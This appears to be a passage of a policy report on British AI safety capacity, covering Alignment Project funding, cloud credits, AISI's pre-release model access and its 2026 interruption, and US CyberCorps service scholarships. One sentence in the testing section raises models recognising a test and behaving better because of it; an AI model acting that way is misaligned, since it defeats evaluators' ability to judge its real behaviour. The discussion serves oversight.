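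But OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI. Under the fund's rules, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and AISI does not appear to have published which funders did so. Some contributions also come with conditions. The Canadian institute reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that distributes the money. It is reasonable for a country to support its own scientists, but a company could use the same freedom to favour research questions that suit it.

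Zico Kolter, one of the fund's seven advisers, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and was an adviser before OpenAI gave any money. Still, even if OpenAI takes no part in selection, one of its board members helps set the priorities that guide AISI's choices.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how companies affect the choice of research questions. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour questions about products and activities it could sell, according to a University of Sydney summary (2018). A company can have this effect just by choosing what to pay for, as with privately funded fellows.

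OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labour is sensible because the companies own the computers. But it leaves experiments on the most advanced models largely to the companies that sell them, and those experiments are the most likely to produce results that embarrass the companies.

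The evidence on research agendas is less settled than the review's count suggests. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* describes a long dispute in which some researchers found that industry skews academic work towards private needs and others found no significant skew. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from interviews, surveys and case studies, and scientists may not notice what influenced their choice of topic.

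There is better evidence on how company funding relates to research results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research and found that manufacturer-funded work reported more favourable results and conclusions than work with other funding. The usual checks for poor study design did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were also 17 per cent less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review drew on 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials.

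Mixing company money with other money may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The Alignment Project is a mixed fund, so the 80 per cent figure is the closer comparison, though it is still high. Neither figure measures bias directly, because companies may pay for big trials mainly when they already expect the product to work.

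The pattern can also go the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, researchers without industry money reported larger benefits than researchers with it. A larger share of the sponsored papers still favoured the drug in their conclusions (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance. Academics have their own reasons to exaggerate in early-stage research, since striking results are easier to publish.

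The medical findings about results probably don't apply to much of what the Alignment Project funds. A theorem about incentives doesn't test a product that the sponsor wants to sell, as a drug trial does, and other mathematicians can check the proof. The findings would apply much better to a project that measured how often OpenAI's safeguards fail. The research on agendas carries over more easily, because funders in any field can prefer some questions to others. There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety research. AISI could make one easier by publishing which funders scored applications and what they preferred.

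### What computing credits are worth

AWS promised the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Researchers need computing power for experiments such as training a model to hide something and then trying to detect it. How much computing the credits buy depends on the hourly price of an AI processor. The prices below are invented but plausible.

| Price of one processor hour | Hours that £5 million buys | Hours for each of 60 projects | Share of a Llama 3.1 training run | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
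|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2.5 million | 41,700 | 8% | 19 days |
| £3 | 1.67 million | 27,800 | 5% | 13 days |
| £6 | 0.83 million | 13,900 | 3% | 6 days |

Meta reported using about 30.8 million processor hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia processors of a similar class to those Meta used.

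At £3 an hour, each project could run eight processors for almost five months, which is enough for serious experiments on small and medium-sized models. All 60 projects together would have about a twentieth of the processor hours Meta used to train one model in 2024, and the largest runs since then have almost certainly used far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using much less, 2.8 million hours for the final training of its V3 model. The credits would cover 60 per cent of that, although DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments.

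Public machines can supply computing on a larger scale. Isambard-AI could deliver nearly 48 million processor hours in a year if it ran continuously. Reserving 3.5 per cent of that time for safety researchers would match the value of the whole AWS gift, assuming each processor hour is worth £3. AISI has priority access to public computing, but there doesn't seem to be a fixed share for outside safety researchers.

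The American equivalent relies much more on companies. The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It combines government supercomputers with donations, including $30 million of technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Its capacity is hard to express as a single figure because it combines different machines, credits and software. Safe and trustworthy AI was among its first priorities, along with health and the environment, but it too appears to have no fixed share set aside for safety.

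Charities can also run computers for researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lets approved projects use its cluster without any limit on processor hours, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. Users wait in a shared queue, so they may get more or fewer hours than credits would guarantee, depending on who else is using the cluster.

Credits are valued at the supplier's list price, but large customers often pay less. Suppose AWS lists a processor at £6 an hour, sells it to big customers for £3 and spends £1.50 on running it. Credits of £5 million then buy about 833,000 hours. A big customer could have bought those hours for £2.5 million, and AWS spends £1.25 million supplying them, or less if the machines would otherwise have been idle. The credits are still useful to a scientist who would have had to pay the full price, but they shouldn't be added to cash pound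 for pound. The government does not appear to have said whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. If it includes all £5 million, the average cash grant falls from £450,000 to about £367,000.

Cloud credits usually expire, which suits companies better than universities. If a project has a year's credits and its main researcher arrives five months late, then uses them at the planned monthly rate, 42 per cent will expire unused. The team could try to use them faster, but an experiment often depends on the result of the previous one. AISI told applicants that it would explain later how the credits would be allocated.

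Credits also tie researchers to one supplier. They write software for its systems and store their data there, and when the credits run out they must pay or move everything. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that technical barriers and charges for moving data make it hard for British customers to switch cloud providers. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warned of overdependence on foreign technology firms when OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund. Boost has a commercial interest in making this warning, but the risk can still be real.

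Model credits can distort research more than cloud credits do. A scientist with a free allowance for one company's models will naturally study those models, and may learn little about others. If the company withdraws the version the scientist used, nobody can repeat the experiments.

### What testers see before a release

Under AISI's voluntary agreements with developers, testers of a closed model normally see only its answers to their questions. If the model refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether it could have carried it out. A developer can help them find out by switching off some safeguards or supplying a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

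A lack of direct access to weights and training data limited AISI's tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* in 2025. With the weights, testers could examine a model's internal calculations for signs that it recognises a test and behaves better because of it, and the training data would let them check whether the model had already been trained on their questions. Testers also have to trust that the version they tested is the one the developer later sells.

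### The interruption of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the House of Commons on 9 September, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

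On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model from an American company (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

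The official reason was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This makes some sense for a model that can break into computer networks, because a government will want to fix its own weaknesses first. But Britain has networks to protect too, and a delay leaves its testers less time to find out what the model can do before criminals get it.

On Sunday 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited a gathering of ministers and AI executives hosted by King Charles III with helping to secure it.

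Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The date of the request does not seem to be public. AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the beginning of September, so that gap lasted about six weeks, or perhaps longer if Anthropic did not provide the model in October.

It is also unclear how much access AISI lost. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the press reports name only Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named as under test in October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reports had not mentioned any request to Google, so this example did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing.

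Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. He was more careful when asked how long the arrangement would last, saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

### Legal powers or goodwill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the party had not introduced a bill more than a year after winning. It argues that AISI should become the regulator and enforce a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people at most tasks. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie makes a less drastic case, arguing that the promise was based on abilities that were hypothetical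 in 2024 but that models now have.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also pressed ministers in its September letter, published by UK Parliament, on how confident they were that developers test their models adequately before release. It asked whether companies have to report incidents such as a recent one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. AISI's warnings have become stronger too. The Straits Times reported that AISI told the prime minister in November that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it remained highly uncertain.

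A law could require developers to give AISI a minimum time for testing, access to the weights under secure conditions and proof that they had not changed the model afterwards. The European Union's AI Act goes part of the way. It allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses.

But a British law would probably not have prevented the autumn interruption. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there. An American company is also unlikely to defy the White House for a British regulator when most of its staff and computers are in the United States. Legal powers would be more useful against a developer that refused access for commercial reasons.

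Supporters of the voluntary system argue that it gets AISI more from companies than a law could. According to DSIT, Narayan has described the aim as working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a model. That works best if a company shows AISI unfinished models and lets its own engineers explain strange results. A company with a legal duty might provide only what its lawyers decide to hand over. It could also release its models later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union.

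When access depends on a company's goodwill, a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, much like a scientist who hopes for another grant. No public evidence shows that AISI has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

Parliament could combine the two approaches by requiring access to any model on sale in Britain and leaving earlier testing to voluntary agreements. If an agreement failed, AISI would still have access to models on sale, but it would lose the chance to find faults before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to develop ways to verify what AI companies are doing. They also want Inspect, its free software for running tests, to become an industry standard. These measures would keep AISI useful if access were interrupted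 again, but the government wouldn't learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

An international agreement could deal with the problem that a British law can't. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants the G20 countries, including the United States, to accept that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027. When Burnham proposed common global standards in September, Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

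## Scholarships that must be repaid with government service

A government that borrows engineers or tests unreleased models depends on companies, and sometimes on another government. It can reduce this dependence by training its own experts, if they then work for it. Service scholarships are meant to ensure that they do, by requiring recipients to work for government or repay the money. The best-documented American example in a field close to AI testing is CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which has trained cybersecurity specialists since 2001 and expanded into AI in 2026.

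### The CyberCorps contract

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the programme with the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Homeland Security. The NSF gives grants to universities, which choose the students. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* contains the 2026 terms. Undergraduates receive $27,000 a year and graduate students $37,000, on top of tuition and compulsory fees. Each also gets $6,000 a year for job fairs, books, equipment and professional certificates. Support lasts three years at most. Scholars must be American citizens or permanent residents and must agree to the background checks that most federal security jobs require.

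In return, scholars spend their summers in government internships and, after graduating, work for a government organisation for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. The host agency pays the interns. An internship lets both sides see whether they suit each other and allows the security clearance process to start well before graduation. Scholars must find their own internships and jobs, according to the National Science Foundation's *FAQ*, although the programme holds job fairs and circulates vacancies. Agencies can hire them without a competition and later make them permanent, a privilege that Tech Force fellows lack.

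A scholar has 18 months from graduation to start a qualifying job and five years to complete the service, according to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). If the scholar misses the deadline, the award becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, a scholar who breaks the agreement before completing a year of service owes the full amount. After that, the debt shrinks in proportion to the service completed. On a two-year obligation, a scholar who resigns after eleven months therefore owes the full amount, while resigning after twelve would reduce the debt to half.

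The National Science Foundation (NSF) can postpone the obligation for further study, family or medical leave, military service or other exceptional circumstances. It can cancel the debt for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Its *NSF Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program (CyberCorps® SFS)* (2023) explains how to apply for either. These terms do not automatically postpone the obligation when the government stops hiring. A scholar has to ask, and NSF decides case by case.

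### The extension to AI

In 2022 Congress told NSF to study whether a similar scholarship could work for AI. NSF decided to widen CyberCorps, which it renamed CyberAICorps in February 2026, instead of starting a separate programme. Universities can now choose between two kinds of training. One trains cybersecurity specialists, who take at least four courses in cybersecurity and two in AI. The other trains AI specialists to protect AI systems from attack, and they take at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity.

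Fourteen universities won the first awards in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. An award cannot exceed $2.5 million over three years. If a graduate scholar costs $60,000 a year, and each university also claims the $12,000 per student that NSF allows for running the project, one full award pays for about 17 people on two-year courses. Fourteen full awards would train roughly 240 people, and the first would probably graduate in 2028.

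Someone who has learned to attack and defend AI systems is well prepared to test a model's safeguards, and an earlier CyberCorps grant paid for developing a course on AI alignment. But the Department of Commerce, which houses the American testing centre, has hired only 72 of the 4,724 scholars the programme has placed since 2001, compared with 846 hired by the National Security Agency.

### How many scholars find posts and stay

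By October 2025 the programme had enrolled 6,146 students. The National Science Foundation reports that 95.3 per cent of graduates found qualifying posts, but this excludes 410 graduates who were still looking. Including them lowers the rate to about 88 per cent. The exclusion matters little in a normal year, when most of those still looking soon find a post, but it overstates the programme's success when hiring has stopped. Neither percentage is exact, because the yearly figures in the table they come from don't add up to its totals.

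Most scholars used to find work quickly. Of those who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 81 per cent did so within six months of graduating. Ninety people, or 3 per cent, took longer than 18 months, so the deadline has not always been final. These figures exclude people who never found a job. Since the programme began, 170 graduates and 123 people who did not finish their degrees have gone into repayment, together about 5 per cent of everyone enrolled.

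Evidence on retention is much weaker. NSF updated its tracking system too late to use it for the 2025 figures, so it relied on surveys. Among 440 former scholars who had completed their service between one and eight years earlier, 48 per cent reported less than three years in their first post. Some may still have been in that post, and the survey counts a move to a different job at the same agency as leaving it. The survey therefore can't show how many scholars stayed in public service once their obligation ended.

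In the programme's evaluation, 72 per cent of supervisors said that its graduates were better than colleagues in similar jobs. The survey recorded opinions, not measured performance, but it gives no sign that the scholars were hard to place because agencies thought them weak.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told NSF to set up a process for identifying, reducing and reporting the programme's risks. NSF says it has done so, but its description of the process names none of the risks it found. A fall in government hiring should have been near the top of the list, since the contract succeeds only if the government hires the graduates.

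### The student's risk

A scholar owes a debt *D* if they don't find a qualifying post in time, and nothing if they do. If the probability of finding one in time is *p*, the expected debt is (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose an award is worth $120,000, a realistic figure for a two-year master's degree. The stipend and allowance come to $86,000 at the 2026 rates, which leaves $17,000 a year for tuition. The expected debt is $6,000 at *p* = 0.95, which is close to the programme's published rate, and $60,000 at *p* = 0.5.

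Interest adds to the debt. A scholar might receive $60,000 at the start of each of two years, graduate at the end of the second and then search for a government job for 18 months. The first payment would accrue interest for three and a half years and the second for two and a half. At a hypothetical simple interest rate of 8 per cent, the scholar would owe $148,800. The table applies this calculation to 300 scholars and includes the 88 per cent placement rate, which counts everyone still looking as unplaced.

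| Probability of a qualifying post | Expected debt per scholar | Expected debt with interest | Scholars in debt, out of 300 | Total they owe, without interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $6,000 | $7,440 | 15 | $1.8 million |
| 0.88 | $14,400 | $17,856 | 36 | $4.3 million |
| 0.5 | $60,000 | $74,400 | 150 | $18 million |

At *p* = 0.95, nineteen in twenty scholars owe nothing and one owes $120,000, so none owes the expected amount. The $120,000 debt is more than the average first salary of a master's graduate, which is about $88,000.

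Even with a 50% chance of having to repay it, a $120,000 scholarship is better than a loan of the same amount, which the student would certainly have to repay. But a student who had known the odds might have chosen a cheaper degree or stayed in a job. One scholar in New Jersey gave up a ten-year corporate career to enrol. People like him signed up when nearly every scholar found a government post, and the odds worsened after they had spent the money.

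Scholars have some influence over *p*, since they can get good marks, apply widely and be willing to move. The government has far more, because it decides how many posts exist, whether to freeze hiring, how fast to issue clearances and which employers count. It normally makes sense for the party that can prevent a loss to bear it, but here the scholars do. A freeze also affects every scholar at once, so they compete with each other for the few vacancies left.

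The last column shows that scholars owe the government more when it hires fewer of them. The contract gives officials no financial reason to protect scholars when they cut jobs, though nobody has suggested that they froze hiring to collect student debt.

### Withdrawn offers and cancelled internships

The job market for scholars was tightening even before the Trump administration took office. At the programme's job fair in January 2024, 835 students met 426 agency representatives. A year later there were 946 students and 338 representatives.

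The administration froze federal hiring later that month. From February 2025 agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers to scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Some managers who might have hired scholars had been dismissed or had taken payments to leave. In July the programme's administrators advised scholars to "get creative" and look at state and local government, and reminded them that working for a government contractor would not count towards their required service. In August the programme cancelled its job fair for the following January.

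In the summer of 2025, 27 universities in NSF's scholarship program partly made up for the missing internships by giving 76 of their own scholars paid research work in cybersecurity. The work may have taught the scholars as much as an internship would have, but it didn't introduce them to an agency that might hire them.

By the autumn more than 200 scholars had organised to seek help from Congress and lawyers. One, who already had over $100,000 of undergraduate debt, told Route Fifty that the scholarship could add another $150,000 of debt. Several told reporters that they regretted joining, and one suggested the government should consider ending the programme if it couldn't keep its side of the agreement, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*. The White House had proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65 per cent. NSF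 stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

In early November OPM promised a "mass deferment" of the 18-month deadline once the government shutdown ended. Its spokeswoman said that "no scholars have been sent to repayment", according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. NSF's table lists 170 graduates in repayment a month earlier, so she presumably meant that nobody had gone into repayment because of the current job shortage. An organiser of the student group welcomed the news but said more time would do little while the government wasn't hiring.

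A more concrete offer came in December, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for defending American networks, opened 100 internships to scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students*. The internships were temporary, lasting at least twelve weeks and starting in May 2026. Meanwhile OPM was recruiting for the Tech Force at nearly twice the average scholar's starting salary.

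CISA couldn't fund the internships because its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, lost its funding in February in a dispute over immigration enforcement. At a virtual job fair that month, CISA warned applicants that it could hire nobody until the funding returned. In April it cancelled the whole summer programme. One official apologised to applicants for "the run-around this process has now given you two years in a row", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). CISA said it was still hiring some scholars who had graduated, for jobs it considered critical.

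An OPM official said in April that the agency expected to place nearly all eligible scholars within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. OPM had promised a mass deferment five months earlier, but the same article described it as still to come.

The department's funding returned about two weeks later. At almost the same time, OPM and NSF told universities that new scholars must acquire AI skills, even those joining the older version of the programme. Their email warned that students without a significant AI background would not be employable in two or three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026). The warning may help students who are still choosing courses, but it was less useful to about 300 current scholars, who were trying to get hired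 with the training the government had already chosen for them. One told CyberScoop that it was impossible to tell how much of their difficulty came from lacking AI skills.

In the email, OPM and NSF did suspend the programme's target of placing at least 70 per cent of its scholars in federal executive agencies, because agencies couldn't meet it. The target had limited how many scholars could go to state governments, national laboratories or universities.

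The position at the end of 2026 is unclear. CISA could have restored the internships once it had money, but there seems to be no public report that it did. OPM does not appear to have published how many scholars it placed after April, whether the mass deferment took effect, or how many scholars have gone into repayment since its statement in November 2025. The number in repayment matters more now because a scholar who graduated in May 2025, in the middle of the freeze, reached the 18-month limit in November 2026. Without a deferment, that scholar's award is now due to become a loan.

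The damage may outlast the freeze. Students need a professor's recommendation to join the programme, and a former White House official told Route Fifty that professors may hesitate to recommend good students if previous ones ended up in debt.

### Evidence from law, medicine and teaching

Other professions have used similar contracts for longer. *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) reports an experiment with one of them at New York University's law school. The study followed applicants interested in public interest law, which pays far less than corporate practice, and a lottery gave them one of two kinds of financial aid. Some took out loans, which the school promised to repay if they went into public interest work. Others paid reduced tuition from the start but had to repay the school if they chose other work.

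The two packages were worth the same. Under either one, graduates who chose public interest law got free tuition and those who chose a corporate firm paid. The only real difference was whether students thought of themselves as in debt while they studied. Those with reduced tuition were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to go into public interest law. When applicants learned the lottery result before deciding whether to accept their place, those offered reduced tuition were also twice as likely to enrol.

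Field's explanation is that many people dislike being in debt for reasons beyond its financial cost. CyberCorps uses the version that worked better, a grant that becomes a loan only if the student doesn't serve. Field's results suggest that this attracts more people than a promise to repay their student loans later would. But it also makes the risk easy to overlook, because scholars think of the money as a prize until it turns into a loan. This may explain why so many felt deceived in 2025. The law students could also choose between careers, whereas many CyberCorps scholars wanted to serve but couldn't find a qualifying job.

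Health services provide far more cases but weaker evidence. Many countries pay to train doctors and nurses who agree to work in places that struggle to recruit them. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Till Bärnighausen and David Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes, 34 of them American. On average, 71 per cent of participants had completed their service or were still doing it.

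Six of the seven studies that made the comparison found participants less likely than other health workers to stay in the area where they were first posted. However, eleven of thirteen studies found them more likely to work in some underserved area later. If CyberCorps scholars behave similarly, many will leave their first agency but stay in public service, and the programme's figures on time in the first post would not show this.

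None of the 43 studies was an experiment. A student who signs up to work in a remote district may have wanted to work there anyway, so the difference could come from who applies rather than from the contract. Bärnighausen and Bloom therefore concluded that the studies could not show that the schemes had increased the supply of health workers. CyberCorps has the same problem. Some scholars told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work for the government, while others had never considered it until they needed to pay for a degree. Only the second group is a clear gain for public service, and nobody has published its size.

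The federal TEACH grant shows how paperwork can go wrong in these schemes. It gives trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year. In return, they must teach a shortage subject in schools that serve poor families for four of the eight years after finishing their course. Otherwise the grant becomes a loan, with interest from the day the government paid it. GAO reported that by March 2015 the grants of about 36,000 of more than 112,000 recipients had become loans. A 2018 study for the Department of Education put the share at 63 per cent among recipients who had begun their service period before July 2014.

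Many of these people never took a qualifying job. Others were teaching where they had promised to, but lost their grants because a yearly form arrived late or lacked a signature. GAO found more than 2,000 grants that the loan servicer had converted by mistake. After the broadcaster NPR reported on the problem in 2018, the department let teachers apply to have their loans turned back into grants, and in 2021 it changed the rules so that a missing form alone no longer triggers conversion.

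CyberCorps has a much better record than TEACH. About 5 per cent of its students had entered repayment by October 2025. It is smaller and more selective, and a professor at each university keeps track of the scholars. But under both contracts, someone who tried to serve and couldn't must apply for and win an exception to be treated differently from someone who refused.

### Sharing the risk more fairly

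The simplest change would be to offer a scholarship only when an agency has a job for the student afterwards. Scholars themselves suggested this in 2025. The Defense Department's SMART scholarship already assigns each student to a laboratory or other defence site that expects to employ them. But agencies would have to plan jobs two or three years ahead, and most have budgets for only one year. There would probably also be fewer scholarships, although a scholarship that leads to no job adds nobody to the government's workforce.

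A promised job is worth little if the agency can withdraw it without penalty, as several agencies did in 2025. The contract could therefore cancel the debt of any scholar who applied for a reasonable number of posts, turned down no suitable offer and still found no job. In the example of 300 scholars, the government would give up $1.8 million at *p* = 0.95, or 2.5 per cent of the programme's $72 million budget for 2025, and $18 million at *p* = 0.5, or a quarter of the budget. The loss would grow as hiring fell, so the government would have a reason to exempt scholars from a hiring freeze. Some scholars might apply half-heartedly to escape both the service and the debt, but universities already monitor scholars' progress and could check their applications.

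Work for more kinds of employer could also count as service. CyberCorps already accepts state and local governments, national laboratories and some non-profit organisations, but not government contractors. If a wider list raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected debt on a $120,000 award would fall from $60,000 to $36,000. For AI safety, the list might include independent organisations that test models for the public. It shouldn't include the companies that build the models, because the public would then be paying to train their staff. A sensible compromise would open the wider list only to scholars who had searched for a government post for a year without success.

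Automatic deferment would cost the least. The 18-month clock could stop during a general hiring freeze, or when the agency that made an offer has no funding. Scholars wouldn't need to apply, and OPM wouldn't need to announce anything. Interest should stop as well, because otherwise a year's delay at 8 per cent would add $9,600 to a $120,000 debt. But deferment only postpones the problem, so it suits a shutdown of a few weeks or months much better than a lasting cut in the number of jobs.

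Reducing the debt month by month from the first day of service would remove the sharp difference between serving eleven months and serving twelve. NSF could also give applicants the placement rate of the latest graduates, including those still looking for a job. This would deter some applicants, but they would be the ones least able to afford the debt.

None of these changes would stop an AI company from hiring the best graduates. If a company paid a scholar $150,000 a year more than the government, the scholar could repay a $120,000 debt with about a year's extra pay, before tax. The government could raise the penalty for leaving, but under the present contract, scholars it had failed to hire would also have to pay more. It would first have to change the contract to charge only scholars who had turned down a suitable job.

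## How far scholarships and other incentives increase the number of trained people

Unlike CyberCorps, many public scholarships in AI don't require recipients to work for government, so their main justification has to be additionality, meaning that they train people who would not otherwise have trained. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a scholar would have done without the money.

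### What 100 scholarships add

Some of the best evidence comes from conversion courses in England, which are master's degrees in AI and data science meant mainly for graduates of other subjects. For students starting between 2020 and 2023, the government gave universities £3.5 million to develop courses and £10 million for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each. The scholarships were for women, Black students, disabled students and some other under-represented groups. Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated the programme for the Office for Students, England's university regulator. A third of the scholarship holders he asked said they would not have enrolled without the award, 24 per cent were unsure, and the rest might have enrolled anyway. He expected about 90 per cent of all students on the courses to finish.

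The number of graduates a programme adds is

*N* × (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *N* is the number of scholarships, *a* the share of holders who would have trained anyway and *c* the share who finish. The table applies this to 100 scholarships.

| Who counts as additional | Would not otherwise have enrolled | Of whom finish | Scholarship money per extra graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only holders who said no | 33 | 30 | £33,700 |
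| Also half of the unsure | 45 | 41 | £24,700 |
| Also all of the unsure | 57 | 51 | £19,500 |
| UK holders who said no | 50 | 45 | £22,200 |
| Overseas holders who said no | 25 | 23 | £44,400 |

In the first row, 90 of the 100 scholars graduate, but 60 of them would have done so without the money. If each award is £10,000, each extra graduate therefore costs about £33,000. The last two rows differ because half of UK award holders said they would not have enrolled without the award, compared with a quarter of overseas holders.

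These figures probably overstate the effect of scholarships. The question was about one particular course, and 38 per cent of the students surveyed had applied for at least one other conversion course in a similar subject. If a third of the 30 extra graduates would otherwise have taken an AI master's elsewhere, the true increase is 20. Scholarship holders may also exaggerate how much the grant mattered to them, perhaps out of gratitude.

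A scholarship may also increase the number of trained people by attracting applicants who enrol even if they don't win it, but the evidence for this is slight. The Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), a third interim evaluation of the programme's second phase, compares its courses with similar master's degrees outside the programme. On the programme's courses, 23 per cent of students without a scholarship were from the UK, compared with 20 per cent of students on the other courses.

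Tracing unsuccessful applicants would be a better test than asking scholarship holders for their opinions. In 2024–25 universities received 1,974 eligible applications for 810 awards. If the regulator counted how many of the people turned down took an AI degree anyway, it would have a reasonable estimate of *a*. Awarding scholarships by lottery among eligible applicants would give a better estimate, because universities presumably chose the stronger ones. The interim evaluation does not attempt such an estimate. In the first phase, 29 per cent of the enrolled students surveyed had applied for a scholarship and been turned down, so some people do enrol without one.

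The money for developing courses may have increased total numbers more than the scholarships did. The first phase enrolled 7,604 students against a target of 2,500, and only one in eight had a scholarship. The £3.5 million for course development comes to about £460 per student. But some would have studied elsewhere, and most came from overseas. The UK share fell from 56 per cent in the first year to 14 per cent in the third.

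The scholarships did better at changing who trains, which was their main purpose. Women made up 72 per cent of UK scholarship holders in the first phase and 28 per cent of other UK students on the same courses. A programme can change who trains while adding few people overall.

### Why companies pay for so few places

The second phase of the conversion programme also aimed to increase support from industry. In spring 2024, universities expected companies to fund 26 scholarships. By the final monitoring reports, companies had funded 12 and the government 1,578. Companies gave other support worth £5.49 million, mostly in kind, such as mentoring and placements. Even so, 53 per cent of graduates surveyed were dissatisfied with their opportunities to engage with industry.

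The economist Gary Becker gave the standard explanation in the 1960s for why companies are reluctant to pay for general training, meaning training useful to many employers. A company that pays for it can't stop the trained worker from leaving for a competitor that paid nothing. It will prefer to pay for skills that only it can use, or to let students bear the cost and then hire the best of them. A master's degree in AI is about as general as technical training gets. A company could demand repayment from those who leave, but that would resemble the CyberCorps contract and carry the same risk for the student.

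English employers can also sponsor master's-level study through apprenticeships funded by a levy on large payrolls. In January 2026 the government restricted master's-level funding almost entirely to people who start before they turn 22. That excludes most people who want to change career. In the first-phase survey of conversion students, 83 per cent were 25 or older.

### When more money only raises pay

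If a government spends more on AI safety research without training anyone, it may get more researchers or merely better-paid ones. The outcome depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when their pay rises by 1 per cent. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity:

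*E* = *N* × *w*

Here *E* is total spending on researchers, *N* their number and *w* their average pay. If *N* cannot change, all extra spending goes into higher pay. More generally, with an elasticity of *ε*, about 1/(1 + *ε*) of any small increase in spending goes into higher pay. The next table uses an invented field of 1,000 researchers who earn £100,000 each, in which total spending rises by 10 per cent.

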